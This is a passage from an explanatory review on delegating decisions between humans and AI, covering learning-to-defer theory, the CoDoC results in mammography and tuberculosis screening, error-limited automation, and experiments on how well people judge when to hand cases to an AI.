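The argument also assumes that the same answer always has the same loss, which is false if waiting harms patients. A radiologist who reads fewer scans may reach an urgent one a day earlier. The radiologist's correct answer then has a lower loss than the same answer given a day later when working alone, and a lower loss than the model's wrong answer.

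The harm done by one answer can also depend on the answers in other cases. If a clinic has ten biopsy places a week, a false alarm does more harm in a week when those places are full. A team that delegates may recall a different number of patients than either member would alone, so the same false alarm may do less harm in the team. The argument adds up losses case by case, which leaves out such effects.

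### Cases with several parts

Whether delegation can produce a new answer also depends on what counts as one case. Suppose the \$620,000 house consists of land worth \$250,000 and a building worth \$370,000. The human values the land correctly but puts the building at \$250,000, for a total of \$500,000. The AI values the building correctly but puts the land at \$330,000, for a total of \$700,000. If the team treats the land and the building as separate cases, delegating the land to the human and the building to the AI, it gets the correct total of \$620,000, which neither member proposed.

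For each part, the team has used one member's answer, and the limit holds. It fails only for the house as a whole.

Such cases could be common in medicine. For example, the patients in Jabbour and colleagues' study all had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them. If a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, and the clinician recognises only the pneumonia while the AI recognises only the heart failure, neither has the full diagnosis. A team that delegates each condition separately can reach it, but only if the team can divide the task before anyone has solved it and the parts fit together afterwards.

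### The range of answers matters more than the timing

A person who sees both answers and only picks one of them still cannot beat the better answer. Ferrario and colleagues call this arrangement "reliance" and describe it as a selector between two inputs. The limit applies whether or not someone chooses the member before comparing the answers, although the terms "ex ante" and "ex post" suggest that it comes from choosing beforehand.

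Seeing both answers can still help the person choose, because they know whether the answers differ and one may be obviously implausible. This can bring the team closer to the inherent potential, but never above it.

A computer can average two estimates of a house's price or multiply two sets of probabilities, and the result can be better than both members' answers without a person revising anything. Hemmer and colleagues' claim that a gain beyond the individual answers is possible only if the members interact and learn from each other's results is therefore too strong. Under their own formulas, the improvement counts as a collaborative effect.

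The table shows that using both answers and being able to produce a new one are separate properties.

| Mechanism | Uses both answers on a case | Can produce a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation of whole cases | Not necessarily | No |
| A person picks one of two visible answers | Yes | No |
| The clinic recalls a woman if either answer is positive | Yes | No |
| A formula averages two price estimates | Yes | Yes |
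| A person revises freely | Yes | Yes |

A formula is at a disadvantage compared with a person who revises their own answer, because it can use only what that person reports. Nalisnick and colleagues study formulas that receive a single label from the human, since people are usually poor at stating calibrated probabilities. In the example with three conditions, the label "A" leaves out that the human considered B almost as likely. The human's past labels recover only some of this information, because they reflect the human's habits rather than their view of this patient. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that even the best formula of this kind generally loses some of what the human knows.

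Delegation can also be hard to distinguish from joint adjustment when the AI sends the human more than the case itself. In one of Bondi and colleagues' conditions, participants learned both that the AI had deferred on a photograph and what it had predicted, so they could take its prediction into account.

### Yes-or-no decisions

When only two verdicts are possible, a disagreement between the human and the AI covers both, so a new answer has to overturn a verdict they share. Hemmer and colleagues' 2024 preprint described the 25-case example as a set of binary decisions, which would mean that the human and the AI gave the same wrong verdict on all 5 cases they both got wrong. The published version allows more than two outcomes.

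The usual formulas don't overturn agreed verdicts. Let $p$ and $q$ be the human's and the AI's probabilities for yes. Their average favours yes when $p+q>1$. Multiplying them, with both verdicts equally common to begin with, favours yes when

$$pq>(1-p)(1-q),$$

which simplifies to the same condition, $p+q>1$. When the members disagree, this means following whichever of them is more confident, and when they agree, it means keeping their verdict. Both formulas can produce a new probability, but they choose the same verdicts as a rule that picks the more confident member. They are therefore under the same limit as delegation if only the verdict counts.

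A formula can overturn an agreement when one verdict is more common than the other. Suppose 80% of the patients referred to a clinic have a certain disease. The radiologist examines a scan and lowers the probability for one patient to 60%. The AI analyses a blood test and also arrives at 60%. Each would say that the patient has the disease, but each piece of evidence has reduced the odds from 4 to 1.5, multiplying them by 0.375. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the patient has the disease, together they reduce the odds to $4\times0.375^2\approx0.56$, a probability of 36%, so the combined verdict is that the patient does not have the disease.

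A human who revises the verdict could notice the same thing, or find new evidence in the image regions the AI has marked.

When the two members disagree, confidence isn't always a good guide to which is right, even if both are calibrated. A member is calibrated if 80% of the scans they give an 80% chance of a tumour have one, and likewise for other probabilities. The following invented set of 20 scans shows why confidence can still be a poor guide.

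| Number of scans | Human's probability of a tumour | AI's probability of a tumour | Tumour present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 40% | No |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | No |
| 12 | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Yes |

The human gives 15 scans an 80% chance of showing a tumour, and 12 of them have one. The human gives the other 5 scans a 40% chance, and 2 of them have one. The AI's estimates have the same totals, so both are calibrated. Each makes 5 errors alone. A team that follows the more confident member makes 8, because it is wrong on all 6 scans where the two disagree and on the 2 scans where both give 40%.

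Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this danger is general. Any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no verdict will, in some situations, be less accurate than every member, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The rule can still safely follow another member who is completely certain. Otherwise, a member's probability may no longer be calibrated once the other member's probability is known.

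In this example, a record of the outcomes for each pair of probabilities would show that scans had no tumour when the members disagreed and had one when both gave 40%. Following that record would leave no errors, because it would reverse the shared verdict on the last 2 scans, while always using the better individual answer would leave 2 errors.

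## What a delegation rule has to know

A deferral rule has to predict whether the human or the AI will do better on a case, using what the system records about it, such as the image, the patient's age and the AI's output.

### From a confidence threshold to the optimal rule

The simplest rule is a threshold on the AI's confidence, the probability it gives to its preferred answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace this idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on programs that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $c$ for declining, the program should answer only when its confidence is at least $1-c$, which is 90% when $c$ is 0.1.

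A delegation rule with a fixed penalty for deferring assumes that the radiologist is equally reliable on every scan. Suppose the radiologist is right on 98% of one type of scan and 70% of another, and the model is 85% confident on both. The hospital should send the first type to the radiologist and leave the second to the model, but a threshold on the model's confidence can't separate them.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced "learning to defer" to deal with this. Its model can pass a case on, as in Chow's setting, but its training accounts for how the next decision-maker performs. Mozannar and Sontag then developed an objective and a training method that many later systems build on.

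Let $x$ be everything the system sees about a case, and let $y$, $h$, $a$ and $d$ have their earlier meanings, with $d=1$ when the human gets the case. The AI's answer and the assignment can depend only on $x$. Writing $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the team's expected error rate is

$$L(a,d)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-d(x))\,\mathbf{1}[a(x)\neq y]+d(x)\,\mathbf{1}[h\neq y]\bigr].$$

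For any given $x$, the expected error is $1-P(a(x)=y\mid x)$ if the AI answers and $1-P(h=y\mid x)$ if the human does. The best rule picks the smaller of the two, so it gives the case to the human exactly when

$$P(h=y\mid x)>P(a(x)=y\mid x).$$

If the human's time has a cost $c(x)$, the hospital subtracts it from the left side. If the human is right 90% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time and the cost is 0.08, the AI should keep the case, because 0.90 − 0.08 is less than 0.85. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), which covers experts who change over time, starts from the same objective and rule, without the cost.

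The best possible AI would always choose the most probable answer given $x$. Nobody using only $x$ could beat it, so the optimal rule would defer to a human only if the human had information that the AI lacked. Real models fall short of this ideal, so a radiologist may also outperform one by reading the same image more skilfully.

### Training the rule

To learn the rule, a developer needs past cases that each record what the system saw, the correct answer and the human's answer. The error rate is hard to minimize directly because small changes to a model usually leave every answer the same, so they don't show which way to adjust it. Mozannar and Sontag instead minimize a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

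They treat "defer" as one more class. For each case, the network divides a total of 1 among the ordinary classes and the option to defer. If $s_y$ is the share of the correct class and $s_{\text{defer}}$ the share of deferral, the loss on a training case is

$$-\log s_y-\mathbf{1}[h=y]\,\log s_{\text{defer}}.$$

When the human was wrong, only the first term counts, and the network learns the correct class in the usual way. When the human was right, both terms count, and the network also learns to defer. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the minimum of this loss, over all possible functions, gives the optimal rule. At that minimum the shares are

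$$s_y=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1+P(h=y\mid x)},\qquad s_{\text{defer}}=\frac{P(h=y\mid x)}{1+P(h=y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the three classes of scan have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the radiologist has an 80% chance of being right. The classes get shares of about 39%, 11% and 6%, and deferral gets the largest share, 44%, so the case goes to the radiologist.

A developer can also train the AI without regard to the human, train a second model to predict when the human is right, and compare the AI's probability of being right with the human's. This too leads to the optimal rule in principle, but it can fail when the AI is too simple to learn the whole task. Mozannar and Sontag show this with an example of two groups of cases, in which the human is perfect on the larger group. An AI that can only draw a straight line between the classes does badly on each group when trained on both. Joint training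 lets it focus on the smaller group, where the team needs it.

Training the classifier and the delegation rule jointly made little difference in one recent test. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compared joint training with a two-stage method that trains a classifier, freezes it and then trains a separate network to decide who answers. Joint training with separate networks came within 0.1 percentage points of the two-stage method. Letting the classifier and the rule share a network added 0.3 to 0.5 points. These results are encouraging for a hospital that buys a finished model and cannot retrain it.

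Collecting human answers can be expensive. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists methods that collect answers from only some of the experts for each training case, and others that defer to experts who were absent from the training data.

Sometimes the records don't contain a correct answer. A lender knows the profit from the interest rate it offered a customer, but not what another rate would have earned. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) train the AI and the delegation rule together on such records. They also propose giving people the cases that differ from the training data, because the rule has little basis for predicting how the AI will do on them.

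### How finely the rule must sort cases

Every deferral rule sorts cases into groups that it treats alike. A rule that uses only the patient's age, for example, makes the same decision for every 60-year-old patient. Nalisnick and colleagues ask how fine these groups have to be. They assume that the rule's estimate of the human's chance of being right is calibrated for each group. They also exclude ties, where the human and the AI are equally likely to be right.

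Their theorem is that such a rule makes as few errors as possible if and only if no group mixes cases where the human has the better chance with cases where the AI does. If the human is better on every case in a group, the human's average for the group is also higher, and the rule correctly defers. In a mixed group, any single decision sends some cases to the wrong member. Each of those cases adds the difference between the two chances to the expected error:

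$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl|P(h=y\mid x)-P(a(x)=y\mid x)\bigr|\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{wrong member}]\Bigr].$$

Calibration alone is therefore not enough. Suppose a radiologist is more accurate than the model on scans with implants and less accurate on all others. A rule that groups patients only by age can estimate the radiologist's success rate correctly at every age and still assign many scans to the less accurate of the two.

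The theorem also implies that the rule must put cases with different AI confidence in different groups, because the rule compares that confidence with the human's chance of being correct. The rule can do this if it takes the AI's output, which the system already computes, as an input. Madras and colleagues included this input in 2018, but most later systems estimate the human's chance from the case alone.

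The rule may have to sort cases into finer groups when the human can make finer distinctions. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the rule could come to contain so much of the human's knowledge that the team no longer needs the human. This doesn't follow in every case, because the rule only has to identify where the human is better, not predict the human's answer. For example, a hospital can learn from its records that radiologists do better on scans with implants, even if it has no program that reads those scans well.

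### Information the rule cannot see

Suppose a set of scans look alike to the system, and the model is right on 80% of them. The radiologist has met half of these patients and knows their histories. The radiologist is right on 95% of those patients' scans and 55% of the others. The system has no record of which patients the radiologist has met.

The rule can learn only the radiologist's average accuracy over the whole set, which is 75%. Since this is below the model's 80%, the rule never defers, and the team is right 80% of the time. Someone who knew which patients the radiologist had met would send those scans to the radiologist and the rest to the model. If the model is equally accurate on both halves, the team would then be right on $(95+80)/2=87.5\%$ of scans. More data about the same scans would not help the rule, because its estimate of 75% is already correct.

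Nalisnick and colleagues derive the general result as a corollary of their theorem. Let $z$ be the information that only the human has, $p(z)$ the human's chance of being right given $z$, and $q$ the AI's chance. For cases that look alike to the system, the best rule falls short of perfect assignment by

$$\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\max(p(z),q)\bigr]-\max\bigl(\mathbb{E}_z[p(z)],\,q\bigr).$$

The difference is zero only if the human is at least as good as the AI for every value of $z$, or better for none. In the table, the radiologist's success rates vary while the model's stays at 80%.

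| Radiologist, patients met before | Radiologist, other patients | Average | Rule chooses | Rule's score | Perfect assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | 75% | Model | 80% | 87.5% |
| 95% | 75% | 85% | Radiologist | 85% | 87.5% |
| 95% | 85% | 90% | Radiologist | 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 55% | 65% | Model | 80% | 80% |

Hidden information does no harm in the last two rows, because knowing it would not change who should read a scan.

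The loss can be larger if the AI's accuracy also varies with the hidden information. If the AI were right on 65% of the scans of patients the radiologist had met and 95% of the others, its average would still be 80%, but perfect assignment would be 95% accurate.

Even perfect assignment in this sense falls short of the inherent potential. In the original example, the rule scores 80%, and someone who knew the patients' histories with the radiologist would score 87.5%. If the two members' errors are independent within each half, at least one of them is right on 95% of the scans, but only someone who already knew the answers could reach that score.

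A hospital can recover some of the loss by recording more. Here, a list of each radiologist's earlier patients would be enough. Other knowledge, such as an impression from a conversation, has no obvious place in a database. The radiologist has that knowledge, which is one reason to let people delegate. But Nalisnick and colleagues prefer combining the human's and the AI's answers when hidden information matters a lot.

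### A deferral rule for medical images

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a delegation rule that works with a diagnostic AI the hospital can't modify. Its only input is that AI's score, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease). According to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), training requires the score, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case, but no images. The trained rule typically accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high and defers to the clinician when it is in between.

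Earlier systems searched for the pair of cut-off scores that worked best on past cases. When there are few cases, many pairs tie for best. CoDoC avoids these ties by first smoothing the distributions of scores. The smoothing helped when there were fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from and made almost no difference when there were many.

The largest mammography test used the records of 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. In the English programme, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The table gives sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of women without cancer who are cleared).

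| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to that process, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to that process, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, CoDoC did better than the human readers and the AI on both measures, and the number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Going by the specificities, it raised about a fifth fewer false alarms than the human readers, although Dvijotham and colleagues put the reduction at 25%. The setting that finds more cancers would find about 14 more than the human readers but raise about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as no worse because their test allowed a drop of up to five percentage points.

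CoDoC also improved results with a much weaker AI. In an American data set, radiologists had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 84.5%, while the AI alone had 86.7% and 70.0%. CoDoC kept the radiologists' sensitivity and raised specificity to 90.9%, with about half the readings. But the test set had only about 30 examinations with cancer, so the sensitivity estimates are imprecise.

The results on tuberculosis were more mixed. CoDoC was paired with five commercial AI systems that decide from a chest X-ray whether a patient needs a laboratory test. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three systems but brought no improvement for the two most accurate. Even when Dvijotham and colleagues let the rule defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test cases, it gained almost nothing with those two systems. It therefore failed because the scores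 did not pick out enough cases where the radiologists were better, not because it had too little data or was too simple. A rule that also used the patient's age or symptoms might have found more, but this experiment could not show that.

The English data contain a milder version of the same problem. Among women over 70, the AI raised many more false alarms than the human reader. CoDoC wasn't given anyone's age, but it deferred more often in this group because the AI's scores partly reflected the difficulty of these cases. It recovered much of the AI's loss in this group but did no better than the reader.

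All these results come from historical records, in which clinicians gave their opinions during ordinary work without knowing that an AI would handle the other cases. The tests therefore depend on the assumption that people read deferred cases as well as they would otherwise, which was not true of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

Later work applies the idea in other settings. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that grades liver scarring by choosing between the model and the radiologist. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model at early scarring. The system reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulated several designs on Australian records.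 Using the AI as a second reader or as a filter for cases where it was highly confident raised sensitivity by 1.9% to 2.5%.

Google's mammography AI has since moved closer to clinical use, but in a fixed role. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports on 115,973 British scans in which the AI was the second reader. This reduced human readings by 32%, compared with about two thirds in the CoDoC simulation. A human still read every scan, so the design did not need a rule for deciding which women's scans required a human reader.

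### Automating as much as an error limit allows

An organization may care less about whether a human or an AI is better on each case than about how much work it can hand to the AI without exceeding some error rate. Cho and Sun (2026) give a method for this in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*. In their setting, one AI model proposes an answer and another scores it from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the organization uses the answer without human review. If not, the first model revises it, and after a set number of failed attempts the case goes to a human expert.

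The organization has to choose the threshold and the number of attempts. Before deployment, experts check a sample of the answers that different combinations of the two would release. Cho and Sun then test each combination against the error limit. If experts find 1 error in 100 released answers, for example, a combination with a true error rate of 5% would produce one error or fewer only about 4% of the time. With 30 combinations, one could easily look good by luck, so Cho and Sun require stronger evidence for each. They then select the passing combination that automates the most. If none pass, every case goes to a human.

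Cho and Sun prove that the error rate among released answers stays within the limit with a probability the organization chooses in advance. The proof makes no assumptions about how the AI models work or how good their scores are. It does require that the models stay the same and that later cases resemble the sample.

They tested the method on questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5% and a required probability of 90%. They simulated experts' judgments from the benchmark's corrected answers. The method automated an average of 2.50% of new questions with 1,000 checked answers and 24.17% with 5,000. The error rate among released answers was about 1.2% throughout. In each repetition, the method automated either 25% of the questions or none, depending on whether one combination, which required a perfect score within ten attempts, passed. It passed in 3 of 30 repetitions with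 1,000 checks and in 29 of 30 with 5,000. The extra checks provided enough evidence to use the AI but did not improve it.

Relying only on repeated high scores worked worse. Releasing an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 automated 76.9% of questions, but 5.72% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring three perfect scores in a row met the limit but automated only 1.3% of questions.

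The number of checks needed depends heavily on how far the AI's error rate lies below the limit. Cho and Sun prove that it grows with the inverse square of this margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as many checks. They also prove that no other method can avoid this growth. In one simulation, the number rose from 600 with a margin of five percentage points to 16,300 with a margin of one. On a harder set of financial questions, the best combination had an error rate of 1.48% in the full calibration data, yet it never passed a 5% limit with 800 checks. With a 10% limit, it passed in 22 of 30 repetitions.

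The checks also take time. If checking an answer takes as long as producing one, and 5,000 checks make it possible to automate a quarter of later questions, the checks save time overall only after 20,000 more questions.

This method requires much less information than the optimal deferral rule because it never estimates how well the human would do, so its guarantee covers only the answers the AI releases, not the team's overall accuracy. In the example with the radiologist's earlier patients, the model is wrong on 20% of the scans. A 5% error limit would send all of those scans to the radiologist, who is right on 75%, so the team would do worse than the model alone.

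## Whether the AI or the human delegates better

Developers can train a deferral rule on records of past answers, but a person who delegates usually has only their own sense of how likely they are to be right. Fügener and colleagues call the ability to assess one's own capabilities "metaknowledge". Their experiments suggest that an image model's confidence scores were a better basis for delegating than people's own certainty.

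### Metaknowledge

People can know their overall accuracy and still delegate badly. *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025) separates two parts of accurate self-assessment. Calibration here means how closely a person's confidence matches their success rate over the whole task. Resolution means how much more confident they are on the cases they get right than on the cases they get wrong. Delegating case by case depends mostly on resolution.

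Suppose three radiologists are each right on 70% of scans, and a model is right on 80% of scans of every kind. Anna is equally unsure about every scan, so she can do no better than delegate all of them, which gives 80%. Ben can tell which half of the scans he gets right 90% of the time and which half he gets right 50% of the time. If he keeps the first half and delegates the second, the team is right on $(90+80)/2=85\%$. Carla feels sure about half of the scans, but her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy. If she keeps that half and delegates the rest, she is right on only 70% of the scans she keeps, and the team is right on $(70+80)/2=75\%$, which is worse than the model alone.

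Fügener and colleagues recommend that anyone who delegates keep the cases they are certain about and hand over the rest. Handing over a case that one would have got wrong cannot lower the team's accuracy, however poor the other member is. The policy fails when people are confident but wrong, because they keep those cases, or when they are right but doubtful, because the other member may get those cases wrong.

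### The image experiments

Fügener and colleagues (2022) used 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For each photograph, participants chose among ten classes, each illustrated with 13 examples. The AI, a 2016 image classifier called GoogLeNet Inception v3, classified 77 of the 100 correctly. Its average confidence was 76.9%, so it was well calibrated overall.

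In August 2018, the researchers recruited 449 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group worked alone. A second group could delegate an image to the AI by pressing a button. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but did not see its answer, and they earned five cents for every correct classification, whether they or the AI had made it. The third group supplied the human answers for a team in which the AI delegated.

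The AI delegated an image to a human when its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of the people working alone.

| Who decides | Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 149 | 71.7% |
| Human, who may delegate to the AI | 154 | 74.0% |
| AI alone | – | 77.0% |
| AI, which may delegate to the human | 146 | 87.0% |
| Better individual answer on every image | – | 89.9% |

The team beat the AI only when the AI delegated. The inherent potential was 12.9 percentage points, and delegation by the AI gained 10 of them. Only 3 of the 146 pairs in which the AI delegated scored below the AI alone. The exact threshold mattered little, since accuracy stayed above 84% for every threshold between 65% and 81%. People who could delegate did 2.4 points better than people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They did significantly worse than the AI.

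However, people in the third group classified all 100 images without knowing about any delegation, and the researchers worked out afterwards which of their answers the team would have used. The 87% therefore depends on the assumption that people would do equally well if they saw only the images that were hard for the AI.

The classifier is also old. Later image models make fewer mistakes, which leaves less for people to correct, so we can't assume a ten-point gain with a current system. The results on how well people judge themselves depend much less on the model.

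In a further test in January 2021, the researchers made the task harder for the AI by reducing the resolution of the images, and its accuracy fell to 54%. People working alone scored 48.1%. Those who could delegate to the AI scored 51.2%, handing over only 7.6% of the images. In a simulation, the AI delegated to people whenever its confidence was below 50%, and the team scored about 63%. The researchers chose this threshold by trying many on the same data, but with every threshold below 95%, the team scored higher than either the AI or people alone. The AI's confidence scores thus remained useful on images unlike those it was trained on.

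### Poor self-assessment or dislike of the AI

People might delegate badly because they don't know a good rule, don't want to use the AI, or can't tell which images they will get wrong. To separate these explanations, Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment with 453 new participants, who rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as it liked. The researchers advised another group to keep only images rated 4 and delegate the rest. For the last group, the system applied that rule automatically.

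| Group | Participants | Images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 150 | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 157 | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 146 | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Teaching the rule more than doubled delegation but raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Enforcing it raised accuracy by 2.7 points, which was barely significant. Even with a good rule, neither group's accuracy differed significantly from that of the AI alone, which was more accurate than the humans alone.

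Fügener and colleagues blame poor self-assessment. They split the images by how many people in the first experiment had classified them correctly without help. Among the 59 images that at least 70% had got right, people were more certain about the easier ones, and difficulty accounted for about 65% of the variation in average certainty. Among the 41 harder images, difficulty accounted for only about 1%, and people were about as certain of images that few could classify as of those that most could.

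Delegation followed the same pattern. In the first experiment, the delegation rate for the easier images fell from about 18% for images that 70% of people got right to 2% for images that everyone got right, based on a fitted line. For the harder images, the rate stayed at about 17% to 19% regardless of difficulty.

People did have some metaknowledge, though. In the free-choice group, the answers participants kept were right 43% of the time at certainty 1, 52% at certainty 2, 68% at certainty 3 and 87% at certainty 4. Someone who knew these figures and the AI's 77% would have chosen the same rule the researchers taught. Such knowledge can be missed in the averages for each image, because they do not show whether the people who got a hard image right were more certain than those who got it wrong.

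Two things could explain why the enforced rule gained so little. If the answers people kept under it were also right 87% of the time, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of the images it received. In that case, the gain was small partly because the images people doubted were also hard for the AI, which better self-knowledge would not fix. Alternatively, people may have claimed certainty too often, so that the answers they kept were less than 87% accurate. Fügener and colleagues found some sign of this, since participants under the enforced rule reported high certainty more or less regardless of difficulty, perhaps to stop the system from taking images away from them.

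That last finding also complicates the claim that participants had no aversion to the AI. The main evidence is that people delegated the images they felt unsure about and followed the rule once they knew it. This rules out a general refusal to use the AI. But participants who knew its accuracy could have scored 77% by delegating everything, and most kept far more images than their results justified. Either overconfidence or a mild preference for doing the work oneself would explain this.

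Feedback did not correct the problem either. In February 2021, Fügener and colleagues showed 141 people their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every image. They delegated 12.4% of the images and achieved 54.4% accuracy together with the AI, compared with 12.0% and 53.4% in a group without feedback. Accuracy was much lower than in 2018, which the researchers link to a general decline in the quality of work on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic. In both groups, half the participants delegated no more than one image in a hundred, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who seriously try to learn from feedback.

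### Explanations that reduce overconfidence

von Zahn and colleagues tested professionals instead of online workers. They asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of four apartments each, counting a prediction as correct if it was within 10% of the price. The agents decided which apartments to delegate before making any predictions. Half of the design's interest lies in what happened before that: some agents, chosen at random, first saw plots of how each of eight features, such as living space, affected the AI's predictions on average.

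Without the plots, agents overestimated their success rate by 43.3 percentage points. With the plots, the overestimate fell to 29.3 points, mainly because confidence fell from 54.2% to 43.7%. Delegation rose from 41% to 54% of apartments, and the team's average error fell from €335,426 to €183,929.

The plots helped only when agents could see an apartment before deciding whether to price it themselves. For one of the four apartments, agents had to choose whether to delegate before seeing any of its features. When they chose to price that apartment themselves, the plots made no difference to their errors, so they had not simply learned from the plots how to price apartments.

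Even with the plots, the team did much worse than the AI alone, whose average error was €113,524, so the agents would have done better to delegate every apartment. They had little to add, since perfect assignment would have reduced the error only to €92,450.

In a second study, von Zahn and colleagues recruited 200 people who worked in finance and insurance, and analysed the 152 who passed their attention checks. Participants predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans, and the study measured their confidence on each loan and therefore their resolution. Without explanations, participants were 69.8% confident about loans that people in an earlier test had judged with 80.5% accuracy, and 67.5% confident about loans judged with 46.2% accuracy. Accuracy differed by 34 points between the two groups of loans, while confidence differed by about 2. With explanations, confidence was 66.2% and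 61.0%, a gap of about 5 points.

Accuracy after delegation rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. Confidence fell mainly among participants who thought that the AI's reasoning differed from their own. Explanations therefore seem to work by making people doubt themselves, which can also lead them to delegate cases they would have handled well. Participants also became less confident on the easier loans, where they had already been underconfident.

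### Information about the cases and about the AI

Delegating well also depends on judging the AI's chance of being right, but von Zahn and colleagues argue that people mainly ask whether their own ability is sufficient, without comparing it with the AI's. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), however, participants delegated less when they were confident in themselves and more when they believed the AI was accurate, and their belief about the AI had the larger effect.

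Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether better information on both sides would help. They asked 240 Americans to use a person's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours to judge whether that person earned more than \$50,000 a year. For each of 12 people, participants rated how well suited they and the AI were to making the judgment and decided whether to delegate it. Participants later classified all 12 people themselves, which showed how they would have answered the cases they had delegated.

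A control group received no extra information. A second group could look up data on incomes, such as the share of people in a given occupation who earned more than \$50,000. A third could look up how accurate the AI was for people with a given characteristic, and a fourth could look up both.

| Information | Team accuracy compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Incomes only | +1.7 points |
| AI's accuracy only | +2.5 points |
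| Both | +7.2 points |

Only the last of these gains was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the income data help people assess their own ability and the accuracy data help them assess the AI's, but they acknowledge that the reason for the combined effect is unclear. Participants' ratings partly fit this account. Income data made them feel better suited to the task, while accuracy data raised only their opinion of the AI.

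The two kinds of information also had opposite effects on delegation. People who saw only the AI's accuracy delegated about 1.8 more of the 12 cases than people who saw only the income data. Those who saw both delegated about 0.7 more cases than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if each extra delegation had corrected a wrong answer, accuracy would have risen by less than 6 points, so more delegation alone cannot explain the 7.2-point gain.

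Some of the gain may have come from better answers rather than better delegation. Knowing how many people in an occupation earn more than \$50,000 helps participants judge incomes as well as decide whether to delegate. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that participants with both kinds of information became more likely to correctly classify the cases they kept. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from metaknowledge, though a hospital that gave radiologists similar information could benefit either way.

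### Certainty before the choice and outcomes after it

Average accuracy for a group of cases is still a rough guide to a single case. An AI can instead state how certain it is about each case, and people can learn whether to believe it by seeing how often it is right. *Enhancing AI Use* tests these two kinds of information separately and together.

An earlier conference paper on the same question, *Calibrating Users' Mental Models for Delegation to AI* (Taudien, Fuegener and colleagues, 2022), describes a design with 560 participants in four groups. One group saw the AI's certainty before deciding whether to delegate, one saw the AI's actual result afterwards, one saw both, and one saw neither. The later study covers 56,000 decisions on images. In its main experiment, participants classified each image, then chose whether to use the AI's answer instead, without seeing that answer.

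The table gives the averages implied by a simple regression in the supplement to *Enhancing AI Use*. "Effective delegation" is the study's measure of how often participants made good use of the AI.

| Information shown | Decisions delegated | Effective delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.5% | 6.9% |
| AI's certainty before the choice | 25.0% | 8.4% |
| AI's result after the choice | 17.5% | 6.0% |
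| Both | 29.2% | 9.6% |

Certainty alone made people delegate more. Their delegation also became more effective, but that rise could be due to chance once the analysis allows for differences between participants and between images. Seeing the AI's results alone made delegation rarer and less effective, which fits an old observation about algorithm aversion, that people quickly lose confidence in a program when they see it make a mistake. Only certainty and results together clearly improved delegation, and they also improved overall performance.

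Taudien and her co-authors attribute this to how people form expectations. A user who sees that the AI is only 55% certain expects frequent errors on such images, so an error there is no reason to trust the AI less on images where it is 95% certain. If the user can't see the certainty score, the same error looks like evidence against the AI in general. Users also need to see the results, because otherwise they can't tell whether a score of 95% is reliable.

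The timing supports this explanation. The extra benefit of combining the two was too small to distinguish from chance over the first 50 images, but it was larger and significant over the second 50, as one would expect if people needed to see some results before they could interpret the scores. A trial that gives users only a few cases could therefore miss the benefit. Even so, showing both raised effective delegation by only 2.7 percentage points.

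### Rules that people write in advance

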